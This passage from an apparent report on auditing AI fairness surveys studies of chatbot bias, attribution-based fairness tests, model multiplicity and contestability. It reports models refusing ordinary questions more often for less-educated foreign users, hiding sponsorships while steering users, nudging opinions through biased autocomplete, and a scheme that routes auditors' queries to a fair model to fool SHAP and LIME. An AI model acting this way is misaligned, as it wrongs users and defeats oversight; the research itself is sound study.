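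Open-ended replies are harder to compare. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of random pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore use a net rate:

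net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it.

Here the net rate is zero, which is correct because the name made no difference.

### Answer quality and refusals

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports an experiment that put a short user biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, some testing common misconceptions and the rest taken from science exams. On the misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described a user with little education or non-native English than when there was no biography. On the science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, but GPT-4's was too small to distinguish from chance.

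Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.61% without a user biography. GPT-4 and Llama showed no such increase. In one refusal, Claude told the user that the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Caution doesn't explain this well, since Claude answered such questions correctly for other users. Country of origin alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, Claude did worse for Iranians, while the other two models performed about equally well for Americans, Iranians and Chinese.

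Eloundou and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, got more reassuring results. They took the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations, including 1.1 million from paying users, and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. A language model graded the replies, and its ratings showed no statistically significant difference in quality by gender or race for any of six OpenAI models. The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs of replies, although an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story. The language model's ratings closely matched those of human raters for gender stereotypes but less closely for racial ones, so the racial results are weaker evidence.

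The two studies conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 had the smallest problem with refusals in the first study too, and a first name gives much less information about a person than a biography that mentions poor schooling.

Newer models refuse less often, which leaves less room for unequal refusals. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. The older GPT-4o refused eight questions in Zulu, six in Swahili and none in English. The gap between Zulu and English was two percentage points, as in the bank example. GPT-5.4 refused about two questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures cover only explicit refusals, so a vague answer in Zulu would count as an answer.

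A null result is also informative only if the sample is large. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on requests for career advice, using 30 prompts and eight identities that varied by age, gender and immigration status. Neither model refused anyone. But zero refusals out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so the test could easily have missed a gap as large as Claude's for any single identity. GPT-4 did hedge more, with words such as "might" and "could", when the user was a younger man.

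How a user reveals a trait can affect a model's replies more than the trait itself. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 replies from two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, on gender, race, religion and politics. Users who stated that they were Black got more refusals. When users wrote the instruction in African American English without stating their race, refusals fell almost to zero. The researchers suspect that safety training has made the models sensitive to words that explicitly name groups.

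*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) warns that a bias test will miss such refusals if it grades only the content of answers, because a refusal leaves it nothing to grade. In one set of prompts about nationality, a filter flagged 67 replies as refusals. Hand checking confirmed 63 of them, all from Llama 3.1. The other four were real answers about North Korea that contained a typical refusal phrase. An evaluator who averaged the ratings of the remaining replies would have overlooked the 63 refusals.

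### Suggestions that depend on who is asking

American housing law prohibits racial steering, in which an agent directs buyers to different areas because of their race. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for it. The researchers asked each model to suggest five zip codes (American postal areas) for a home buyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. They described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not state a race. They repeated each combination 20 times, which gave 20,160 data points, and checked whether a model suggested an area more often to buyers who shared the race of its residents.

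Some models steered buyers by race when race was the only information they had about the buyer, and more models did so once buyers described their lifestyle. When a Black buyer in Chicago described a family's needs, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested mostly Black areas on the South Side, many of them poor. They mostly suggested areas on the more prosperous North Side to other buyers who gave the same description. But requests about budget and commuting distance produced little steering outside Houston, where the pattern for Black buyers sometimes reversed. An auditor who tested only one city could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the others.

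Wealth has a more consistent effect. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials with 13 models acting as personal assistants that could look up a user's profile or read their email. The 32 invented users were all called Alex and made the same requests for flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes. Eight of the models systematically suggested more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5's gaps were $92 and $122.

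A gap in flight prices could appear even when the user's income was not stated. There was no significant gap when the assistants could see only the subject lines of emails, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a gap of $175 per flight once it could open two emails. In 97% of those trials, it opened the two financial emails first. Hiding the user's financial information removed most of the gap in flight prices, but hiding their job did not, and hiding their job increased GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. A rule against using one sensitive attribute may therefore achieve little if the assistant can infer that attribute from other information.

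### Sponsored recommendations

A company may also want its chatbot to steer everyone towards whatever earns it a commission. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a choice between two flights, one of them sponsored and almost twice as expensive. The instructions encouraged the models to favour sponsors but did not require them to. Eighteen models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, users who seemed well off got that recommendation 64% of the time and users who seemed poor got it 49% of the time.

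In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. When models suggested a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5 had recommended the expensive flight only 28% of the time in the first experiment, one of the lowest rates. In the second, however, it left out the sponsorship in about 98% of the cases where it suggested a sponsored alternative, one of the highest rates. Its rank among the models therefore depends on whether they are compared on steering or on disclosure.

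Wu and colleagues measured what the models recommended, while Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured what people chose. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports their two randomised experiments with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each participant picked a book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest on average.

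| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

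The accuracy column averages the share of each participant's guesses that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when it was hiding the attempt. Most of those who noticed could correctly name a promoted book. Complaints about this kind of steering would therefore be fairly reliable but rare, since more than three-quarters of the people exposed would not complain even if everyone who noticed did.

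The labels did not reduce sponsored choices by a statistically significant amount. Some people may not notice such labels. In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 29 of the 60 people whose chatbot displayed an advertising disclosure neither noticed it nor clicked on it.

### Influence on opinions

Writing assistants can influence people without recommending anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their posts and later survey answers moved towards that side.

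Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026 (described in Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with autocomplete suggestions that favoured it. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions cannot fully explain the shift.

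The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks beforehand and covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move. Dolan reports that most people who saw the biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and that most participants denied it had influenced them. Some may still have noticed a bias, but few would have filed a complaint. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody has shown how long the shift lasts.

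Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their minds. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training favoured the opposing party. Warnings may have worked here because people can discount an opponent's argument more easily than a sentence they have just written.

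Research on search engines, an older technology, gives similar results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2015 report that biased search results could shift voting preferences by up to 80% in some demographic groups, an extreme figure. In one experiment from a later replication, *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, the number of people holding the favoured view rose by 17.8%, from 135 to 159.

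### Names, labels and changing models

Most of these tests use invented people, and real users seldom state their race before asking about a house. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote many of their user biographies and that such descriptions tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the results. Priyanshu and colleagues include only users who are rich or in financial trouble.

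Names are more natural, but they may be too weak a signal. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four ways of signalling that a user was Black or White: a first name, a dialect, a history of earlier chats and an explicit label. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. Names produced almost no average difference between Black and White users. Dialect and labels often produced one, but its size varied, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice its direction also depended on the signal. The results for gender were similar.

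Tonneau and colleagues also measured how far each signal changed a model's answers, and found that the kind of signal mattered more than the race it indicated. The changes had a correlation of about 0.98 when they used the same kind of signal for both races, but only about 0.66 when they used different signals for the same race.

This is the most serious objection to paired tests. Eloundou and colleagues' null result for names can't show that ChatGPT treats Black and White users alike in general, and a gap produced by a label can't show the opposite. Both findings can still support narrower claims. If a model gives worse legal advice to people who write in African American English, everyone who writes that way is exposed to it, whatever their race, so the right denominator is the number of people who write in that dialect. For names, exposure may be fairly small, since ChatGPT had access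 to the user's name in only about 15% of chats in 2024.

Models also change faster than researchers can publish. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tried to repeat Wu and colleagues' experiment within weeks of its appearance, but only two OpenAI models from the original set were still available through an ordinary account. The researchers added ten open models and found a similar baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor. Samad and colleagues likewise warn that their results are for earlier versions. A test result therefore describes one version on one date, and a bank that replaces the model behind its chatbot needs to run the test again.

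### Personalisation or unfair treatment

Giving different people different answers can be good. A customer who writes halting English may want shorter sentences, and a wealthy traveller may prefer business class. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a case for using demographic clues when this makes answers more useful on average, but they also give the case against it, which is that nobody can reliably infer such traits from a name. In their tests, the model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which would please some of those users and annoy others.

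A researcher can partly answer the objection by choosing questions whose correct answer does not depend on the trait. Tonneau and colleagues did this when they asked whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. The answer depends on the place and the job, not the user's race, so if Black and White users get different answers, some of them are getting wrong ones. The correct answers to the science questions in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test don't depend on the user's education either. Someone who left school early may be well served by a simpler explanation, but not by a wrong answer.

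For matters of taste, researchers can have both users state the same goal. Priyanshu and colleagues had every user ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash still suggested flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. That is hard to call personalisation, because the wealthy users had said what they wanted. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only about $20. Claude had the largest overall gap of any model, so much of that gap may have come from guessing users' tastes when they hadn't stated a preference.

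A model can guess a user's preferences correctly and still steer her without explanation. The models seldom told wealthy users that a cheaper flight existed or that their apparent wealth had affected the suggestions. The argument that personalised suggestions suit the user concerns only the outcome, and she can't correct a guess she doesn't know about. A sentence such as "I've assumed you would pay more for comfort" would let her do so. Sponsored recommendations are harder to justify, because they are made for the company's commission and not to suit the user's tastes.

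Users can already protect themselves from steering to some extent, but only if they suspect it. In Priyanshu and colleagues' study, a numerical price limit almost closed the gap between rich and poor users for most of the capable models. In *Just Ask for a Table*, a short request from the user cut the ten open models' sponsored recommendations about 47-fold.

Researchers could also tell people about the steering and see whether they change their minds. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for a dollar, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Most people who had kept their book still wanted it. This is some evidence that the steering did them little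 harm, but people may grow attached to a book they have already chosen, and the researchers didn't offer them the book they would have found without the chatbot.

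## Tests of a model's reasons rather than its decisions

The chatbot experiments compare the results different people receive. Such a comparison would show nothing wrong if a system gave two groups the same results for different reasons, as with the two hypothetical borrowers in Popoola and Sheppard's survey who both got the loan.

Suppose a bank is choosing between two models. The uniform model uses income for everyone, while the split model uses income for men and debt for women. Four people have applied so far.

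| Applicant | Income | Debt | Uniform model | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | High | Low | Accept | Accept |
| Man | Low | High | Refuse | Refuse |
| Woman | High | Low | Accept | Accept |
| Woman | Low | High | Refuse | Refuse |

Each model accepts half the men and half the women. Their error rates also match, because both models make the same mistakes regardless of who repays. No statistic based on these decisions can distinguish the models.

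The two models differ on a woman with a high income and high debt. The uniform model accepts her. The split model refuses her, although it would accept a man with the same finances. The split model also affects what the refused applicants already in the table need to change before they apply again. The man needs a higher income, but the woman needs less debt, and a higher income would not help her.

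A paired test would catch the split model only if the tester tried someone whose income and debt supported opposite decisions. Researchers have therefore looked for more direct ways to examine a model's criteria.

### Asking people about the inputs

One approach is to ask people whether a model should use each of its inputs. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider every one of its inputs fair, so adding an input can never raise the score. If, out of 100 people, 90 approve of using income, 80 approve of debt and 60 approve of postcode, a model with all three inputs would score between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the groups of objectors overlap.

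The researchers surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, about the inputs in two real datasets. They also asked whether the workers would still approve of an input if it made predictions more accurate or widened the gap between groups. On these datasets, choosing inputs that people considered fair did not reduce outcome fairness much, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable.

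The score depends only on which inputs the model has, not on how it uses them. The split model would get the same score as a harmless model that had access to sex, income and debt but used income for everyone. Conversely, a model with no protected traits among its inputs can still discriminate through substitutes, such as a postcode that indicates race. *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (Xiang and Raji, 2019) criticises an American housing proposal for a similar mistake. The proposal would have shielded algorithms from some discrimination claims if they did not use protected traits or close substitutes, but leaving those inputs out doesn't show that an algorithm has no discriminatory effect.

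### Comparing reasons for similar people

A feature attribution is an estimate of how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. For a simple weighted score,

attribution of an input = its weight × (the person's value − the average value).

High income and low debt are each scored as 1, and low income and high debt as 0, so that both inputs average 0.5. If each model gives a weight of 1 to the input it uses, the accepted man gets +0.5 from income and nothing from debt under either model. The accepted woman gets the same attributions under the uniform model, but under the split model she gets nothing from income and +0.5 from debt. An auditor who compared these two applicants would see the difference without needing the case of the woman with a high income and high debt.

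Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar person to each in the other group. Then do the same in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Calculate everyone's attributions, usually with SHAP, a standard method that divides a prediction among its inputs.
3. Measure how far the two groups' attributions differ.
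4. Shuffle the group labels many times and record how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large.

In symbols, if g(f, x) is the list of attributions for person x under model f, and X₁ and X₂ are the matched people from each group, the score is

GPF = d(E₁, E₂), where E₁ = {g(f, x) : x in X₁} and E₂ = {g(f, x) : x in X₂}.

The function d covers the last two steps. It uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

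average similarity within E₁ + average similarity within E₂ − 2 × average similarity between E₁ and E₂.

The discrepancy is near zero when people resemble the other group as much as their own. The final score is the p-value from the shuffling. A score near 1 means there is no sign of different reasoning, and a score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

The researchers tried the test on one synthetic dataset and eight real ones, which ranged from 1,000 to almost 285,000 people. For each, they trained small neural networks designed to be procedurally fair or unfair. The fair ones used inputs with little connection to the protected trait. In the unfair ones, belonging to one group raised the prediction and belonging to the other lowered it. The fair models scored at least 0.94 on every dataset except one, and the unfair models scored 0.012 or less on all nine.

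| Dataset and model | Procedural score (fair if above 0.05) | Gap between groups in positive predictions (fair if below 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch census, built to be fair | 1.000 | 0.140 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), built to be fair | 1.000 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 0.619 | 0.239 |
| German credit, built to be fair | 0.525 | 0.047 |
| German credit, built to be unfair | 0.000 | 0.117 |
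| Adult income, built to be unfair | 0.012 | 0.180 |

The Dutch and COMPAS results show that a model can have similar reasons for its decisions about different groups and still produce very unequal outcomes. A model given ordinary training on the COMPAS data used race as an input, but its reasons for Black defendants and for others did not clearly differ. Wang and colleagues treat this as a counterexample to the idea that an unfair input makes a procedure unfair.

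The evidence is weaker for the bank's problem, in which different reasoning leads to equal outcomes. All nine models that the researchers built to be unfair also had a gap of more than 0.10 in positive predictions, partly because the researchers had resampled four of the datasets until the data had such a gap. Some of these models passed narrower outcome tests, but none accepted both groups at exactly the same rate, as the split model does with men and women.

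The score is also easy to misread because a p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as the size of the difference. With too few pairs, the test missed some of the deliberately unfair models, while a very large sample could make a trivial difference statistically significant. A high score means only that the auditor found no difference, and the score doesn't measure how many people a difference affects.

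Poor matches can cause false alarms. The German credit data had only 200 people available for testing, so many of the "similar" pairs weren't very similar. When the researchers looked for matches among all 1,000 people, the fair model's score rose from 0.525 to 0.708. They recommend having at least 1,000 people to choose from. A bank with few applicants from a minority group may not have enough close matches, even if its dataset is large.

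The method is more useful for locating a problem. Wang and colleagues compared attributions one input at a time on the Adult income data and flagged sex and relationship status in every run. Relationship status includes categories such as husband and wife, so removing sex alone would have left the model with much the same information.

### Newer measures and what they can miss

Popoola and Sheppard argue that later measures are all partial versions of one principle: among people with the same relevant circumstances, the distribution of explanations should not depend on their protected group. One of these measures, Explanation Difference (EDiff), avoids the matching problem by comparing each person with an altered copy of themselves. The auditor switches the protected trait, leaves everything else alone and adds up the changes:

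EDiff = sum over inputs of the average |attribution as group 0 − attribution as group 1|.

For the bank's four applicants, EDiff is 0 under the uniform model. Under the split model, changing anyone's sex moves 0.5 of attribution from one input to the other, so EDiff is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. However, switching only the trait ignores what else would have been different. A woman's altered copy keeps her work history, which might have been different if she had been a man.

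Other measures compare the quality of explanations between two groups. One checks whether explanations predict the model's behaviour equally well for both groups, and another checks whether tiny changes to the input alter explanations more for one group. On data about reoffending, an auditor who used SHAP for the stability measure would have found no difference between groups (p = 0.96). Combining SHAP with LIME, which approximates a model with a simple formula near one case, revealed a strong difference (p = 0.002). Wang and colleagues had found almost identical results from three attribution methods, but they tested them on simple logistic regression models. Auditors should probably try more than one method on more complex models.

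Developers can also train a model to use similar reasons. One such method reduced differences in explanations by 65–83% in experiments on four datasets. On COMPAS, training only for equal outcomes increased these differences by 14%, so correcting a model's outcomes can make its reasons less equal.

Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method can certify that a model's reasoning is fair from its inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the bank adds software that detects an auditor's artificial queries and sends them to the uniform model, while real applications go to the split model. The auditor then sees only fair explanations. Researchers have made both SHAP and LIME give misleading explanations in this way. This works because both methods test a model on made-up cases that can look different from real ones. An auditor who can inspect the model itself, or compare the queries with logged decisions,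 is harder to fool.

None of the existing measures covers whether people can understand and use the explanations they get. A customer who reads English poorly could get the same attributions as a fluent speaker but be unable to use them.

### The institution around the model

Xiang and Raji object to calling research on the inputs behind a model's decisions "procedural fairness". They describe it as a "narrow and misguided view" of a legal idea. In law, procedural justice concerns the institution around a decision, including who checks the decision and whether anyone can contest it. The objection also applies to the newer measures, because they still assess only the model. The benefits agency's system could score perfectly on all of them and still send the retired driver a useless letter.

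Xiang and Raji are right about the name, but the measures can still help check one safeguard, consistent treatment. Unlike acceptance rates, they could have exposed the split model. But a bad score doesn't establish unlawful discrimination, because American law on disparate treatment depends on intent, which Xiang and Raji point out an algorithm can't have.

### When equally good models disagree

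A model can apply the same criteria to every group and still decide some cases by accident. A bank that retrains its model on the same data may get a different one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, explain that developers make some choices from knowledge of the subject and others by convention. Some choices are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts training. Many possible models perform about equally well but can disagree about individuals. Two models that each misjudge 10% of applicants could disagree about anywhere from none to 20% of them.

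*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) proposes two measures of how much people's predictions depend on the choice between similarly accurate models. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the organisation switched to one particular competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. On the COMPAS data, when competing models could be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best one, discrepancy was over 17% and ambiguity was 44%. These figures depend on how much accuracy an auditor is willing to give up and which types of model count as competitors, so they are not a general rate for AI systems.

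A count of arbitrary decisions needs a measure for each person. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 70 refuse a particular applicant while 30 accept her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of an incorrect decision about her is at least the smaller share, here 30%. A decision is incorrect if it differs from the one the bank's own risk limit would require if the bank knew her true chance of repaying. The bound holds because 70% of the models are wrong if the bank should accept her, and 30% are wrong if it should refuse her.

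This makes it possible to count errors without identifying them. If 100 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are in her position and the models agree about everyone else, a model chosen at random will make at least 30 incorrect decisions on average.

The 30% describes the bank's method of choosing a model, not the probability that this applicant's refusal was wrong. If her true chance of repaying is below the bank's limit, the refusal was correct, no matter how many other models would have accepted her. The calculation also assumes that the bank's data are accurate. Every model would have refused the cleaner whose wages the agency counted twice, so agreement between all the models doesn't prove that a decision is right.

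Models may disagree about an applicant because she is very close to the cut-off, or because there is so little data on people like her that the models' estimates vary widely. If the problem is too little data, the bank could collect more information about her. If she is on the borderline, more training runs won't give the bank a reason to choose one answer over the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether this sort of arbitrariness wrongs anybody. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not a moral problem by itself. An employer with an odd hiring rule may reject a good candidate, but the candidate can apply elsewhere. Arbitrariness becomes a serious problem when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, because the candidate may then lose a wide range of opportunities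 for no good reason.

Suppose the applicant whom 30% of models would accept tries five banks. If each bank trains its own model independently, the probability that all five refuse her is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they all buy the same model, it is 70%. She would average 1.5 acceptances in both cases, so a study of one bank at a time would find no difference. To detect the problem, investigators would have to follow applicants across banks. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to such decisions, so that the same people aren't refused everywhere.

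Freiesleben and colleagues think a split between equally good models can be a reason to overturn a decision, even at one bank. They want organisations to tell people how much the models disagreed. But nobody appeals against an acceptance, so if the bank reversed every refusal on which its models split, it would accept all 100 borderline applicants, including those who fall below its risk limit. Reviewing each case again, or holding a lottery among the applicants, seems easier to defend than automatic reversal.

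### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

Computer scientists often recommend counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have been accepted if you had earned $5,000 more", because they are easy to understand and take fairly little effort to produce. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two purposes these explanations might serve. Recourse means helping someone get a better decision in future. Contestability, as they define it, means giving someone information they can use to demand that an organisation revoke a past decision. Offering recourse presupposes that the decision was acceptable, whereas someone contesting it suspects that it was not.

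The split model refused the woman with a high income and high debt, but it would have accepted her if she had owed less or if she had been a man. Both explanations are true. Paying off her debt would help next time, but only the explanation about her sex gives her grounds to challenge the refusal. Most recourse software would leave that explanation out because it looks for things people can change. A bank that sent her only the advice about debt would conceal the discrimination, even though the advice was true.

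Huang and Grote therefore don't trust organisations to choose which explanation to send. Sending all the relevant ones quickly becomes impractical. A model might accept a white man but refuse an otherwise identical applicant who had only one of those traits, so the bank would have to check combinations of traits. If each trait has two values, the bank has one alternative to check for one trait, three for two traits and 31 for five.

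The explanations can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation that stated the maximum ratio would reveal the mistake, because she would know that hers was lower. But there might be many other true explanations, and the bank could easily send one that didn't mention the ratio. Showing her the records would be simpler and more reliable.

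Freiesleben and colleagues define contestability by whether the decision is wrong. A decision is "normatively contestable" if it misjudges the facts, as when a bank refuses someone who would have repaid. It is "epistemically contestable" if the bank's own risk limit, correctly applied to accurate data, would have led to the opposite decision. If p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with characteristics x, and τ is the lowest probability the bank accepts, the bank should accept when p(x) > τ. It actually accepts when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model's estimate and x̃ is the data it holds. The decision can therefore be wrong because of errors in the model, the data, or both.

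Their main negative result is that counterfactual explanations can reveal a mistake without showing whose decision was mistaken. In a case much like one they construct, a bank should accept anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its faulty model accepts people whose true chance is between 25% and 75%. An applicant with a 20% chance is refused and learns that someone very similar, with a 26% chance, would have been accepted. If people this similar should get the same decision, she has found an error. But her refusal was correct, because the bank should have refused both.

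They also trained a model on the German credit data and found that it refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same applicant asking for 1,382. That is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the applicant should have got the loan. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often, since the model was only 68% accurate on data in which 70% of people were good risks.

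Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common types of explanation. They then compare these explanations with evidence that could justify overturning a decision.

| What the applicant can show | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A very similar person would have got the opposite answer, and should have got the same one | At least one of the two decisions is wrong, but perhaps not the applicant's |
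| An input affects nearby predictions in the wrong direction | Some of the model's estimates are wrong, though its decisions may not be |
| Equally good models disagree about the applicant | A minimum probability that the bank's choice of model leads to an error |
| The bank has incorrect data, and correcting it changes the result | The decision is wrong, if the bank trusts its model |
| New evidence, which the model did not use, changes the result | The decision is no longer justified by everything the bank knows |

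The argument for considering new evidence relies on a theorem that using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if predictions are ideal. Real models are not ideal, and a bank may have no model that can take into account a new job offer or a doctor's letter, in which case someone has to judge how much weight to give it.

The two papers disagree about how much a single counterfactual explanation can achieve. Huang and Grote think that "you would have been accepted if you had been white" may alone be enough to demand action. Freiesleben and colleagues say that such explanations alone are not enough to overturn a decision. Much of this disagreement comes from their different aims. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination and other ethical objections to focus on factual errors. Huang and Grote include discrimination, and they require only enough evidence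 to trigger a review rather than to win it.

Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should welcome proof that it made a mistake. Huang and Grote expect the bank to resist because it may lose money or trust by admitting an error. Huang and Grote's assumption seems safer for designing an appeal process, since people most need one when the bank is uncooperative.

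In practice, their recommendations overlap, since both would let people test the model with inputs of their own choosing. The refused woman could enter her details again as a man and see the answer change. Huang and Grote would limit the number of attempts, because someone with unlimited access could copy the model or extract private data from it. They would also provide a caseworker, since people may not know which facts about themselves are worth testing. This would cost much more than an automatic sentence in a letter. Freiesleben and colleagues say that European data protection law arguably already gives people rights to much of this evidence.

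Testing the model wouldn't help every woman it treats differently. The woman in the table with a low income and high debt could change her sex on the form and still be refused. She would have no evidence of discrimination, even though the model had assessed her by a different criterion from the men. A group of applicants could discover the pattern by comparing their results. Experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) also distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and complaints through the courts from those made elsewhere.

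Neither definition of contestability fits the retired driver's case. The decision to refuse him was correct, so Freiesleben and colleagues would not call it contestable. Huang and Grote require evidence of a possible error, which no truthful explanation could have given him. His letter lacked notice and reasons, and an auditor would have to check for these separately.

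## Surveys and experiments on how people judge a process

An investigator could also ask the driver and the other refused claimants whether the agency treated them fairly. Psychologists have asked people such questions since the 1970s, first about trials and more recently about algorithms. They have learned a good deal about what makes a process feel fair, but a process can feel fair without being accurate or open to challenge.

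### Control over the case and being heard

Thibaut and Walker, who began this research, distinguished process control, or voice, from decision control. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) explains decision control as the power to shape the final result. People who negotiate a settlement keep both kinds of control, while those who go to trial give up decision control but still present their own case.

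Diamond and Zeisel's 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book describes mock trials the pair ran with students. In one, participants faced a charge of business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest neither. The trial was either adversary, with a lawyer for each side, or inquisitorial, with the decision-maker's side gathering the evidence. Both participants and observers favoured the adversary trial. Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) summarise the early research as showing that people think a procedure is fairer if it lets them argue their case, even when they do badly.

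Students in France and Germany also preferred adversary trials, although judges do most of the questioning in their courts. Diamond and Zeisel objected that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two systems, since European lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses. They doubted that students could represent adults in general.

Research on real litigants has largely answered the second objection. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car accident claims worth up to $15,000 to non-binding arbitration, hoping to save court time. MacCoun reports that private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, because arbitration offered people a hearing they would not otherwise have had. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side as more important than winning.

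People's preference for adversary trials doesn't show that they are more accurate. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, the adversary format gave decision-makers a less representative selection of the facts, though it reduced the influence of their existing biases. In an experiment reported in *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980), 111 male students faced a charge they knew they were innocent of, and they rated the verdict as more accurate and less biased when it followed an adversary trial. A claimant who says an agency "got it right" may likewise be responding partly to how the agency treated them.

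Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested in 1990 whether people want to be heard only because it might change the decision. An experimenter set students a target for a work task. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some could give it only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and others had no say. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke. The benefit of having a say therefore has two parts:

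total effect = (before − afterwards) + (afterwards − never).

The first part is roughly the value of possible influence, and the second is the value of being heard without it.

The effect of having a say is weaker in some conditions that resemble the driver's case. MacCoun describes laboratory studies in which having a say mattered less when people learned the outcome before they learned about the process, and when the lack of a say was implicit rather than explicit. The driver's letter began with the refusal and didn't mention an appeal. A letter that said "You may not appeal" would probably have annoyed him more, even though the letter he got was nearly as effective at stopping him from appealing.

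### The effect of winning

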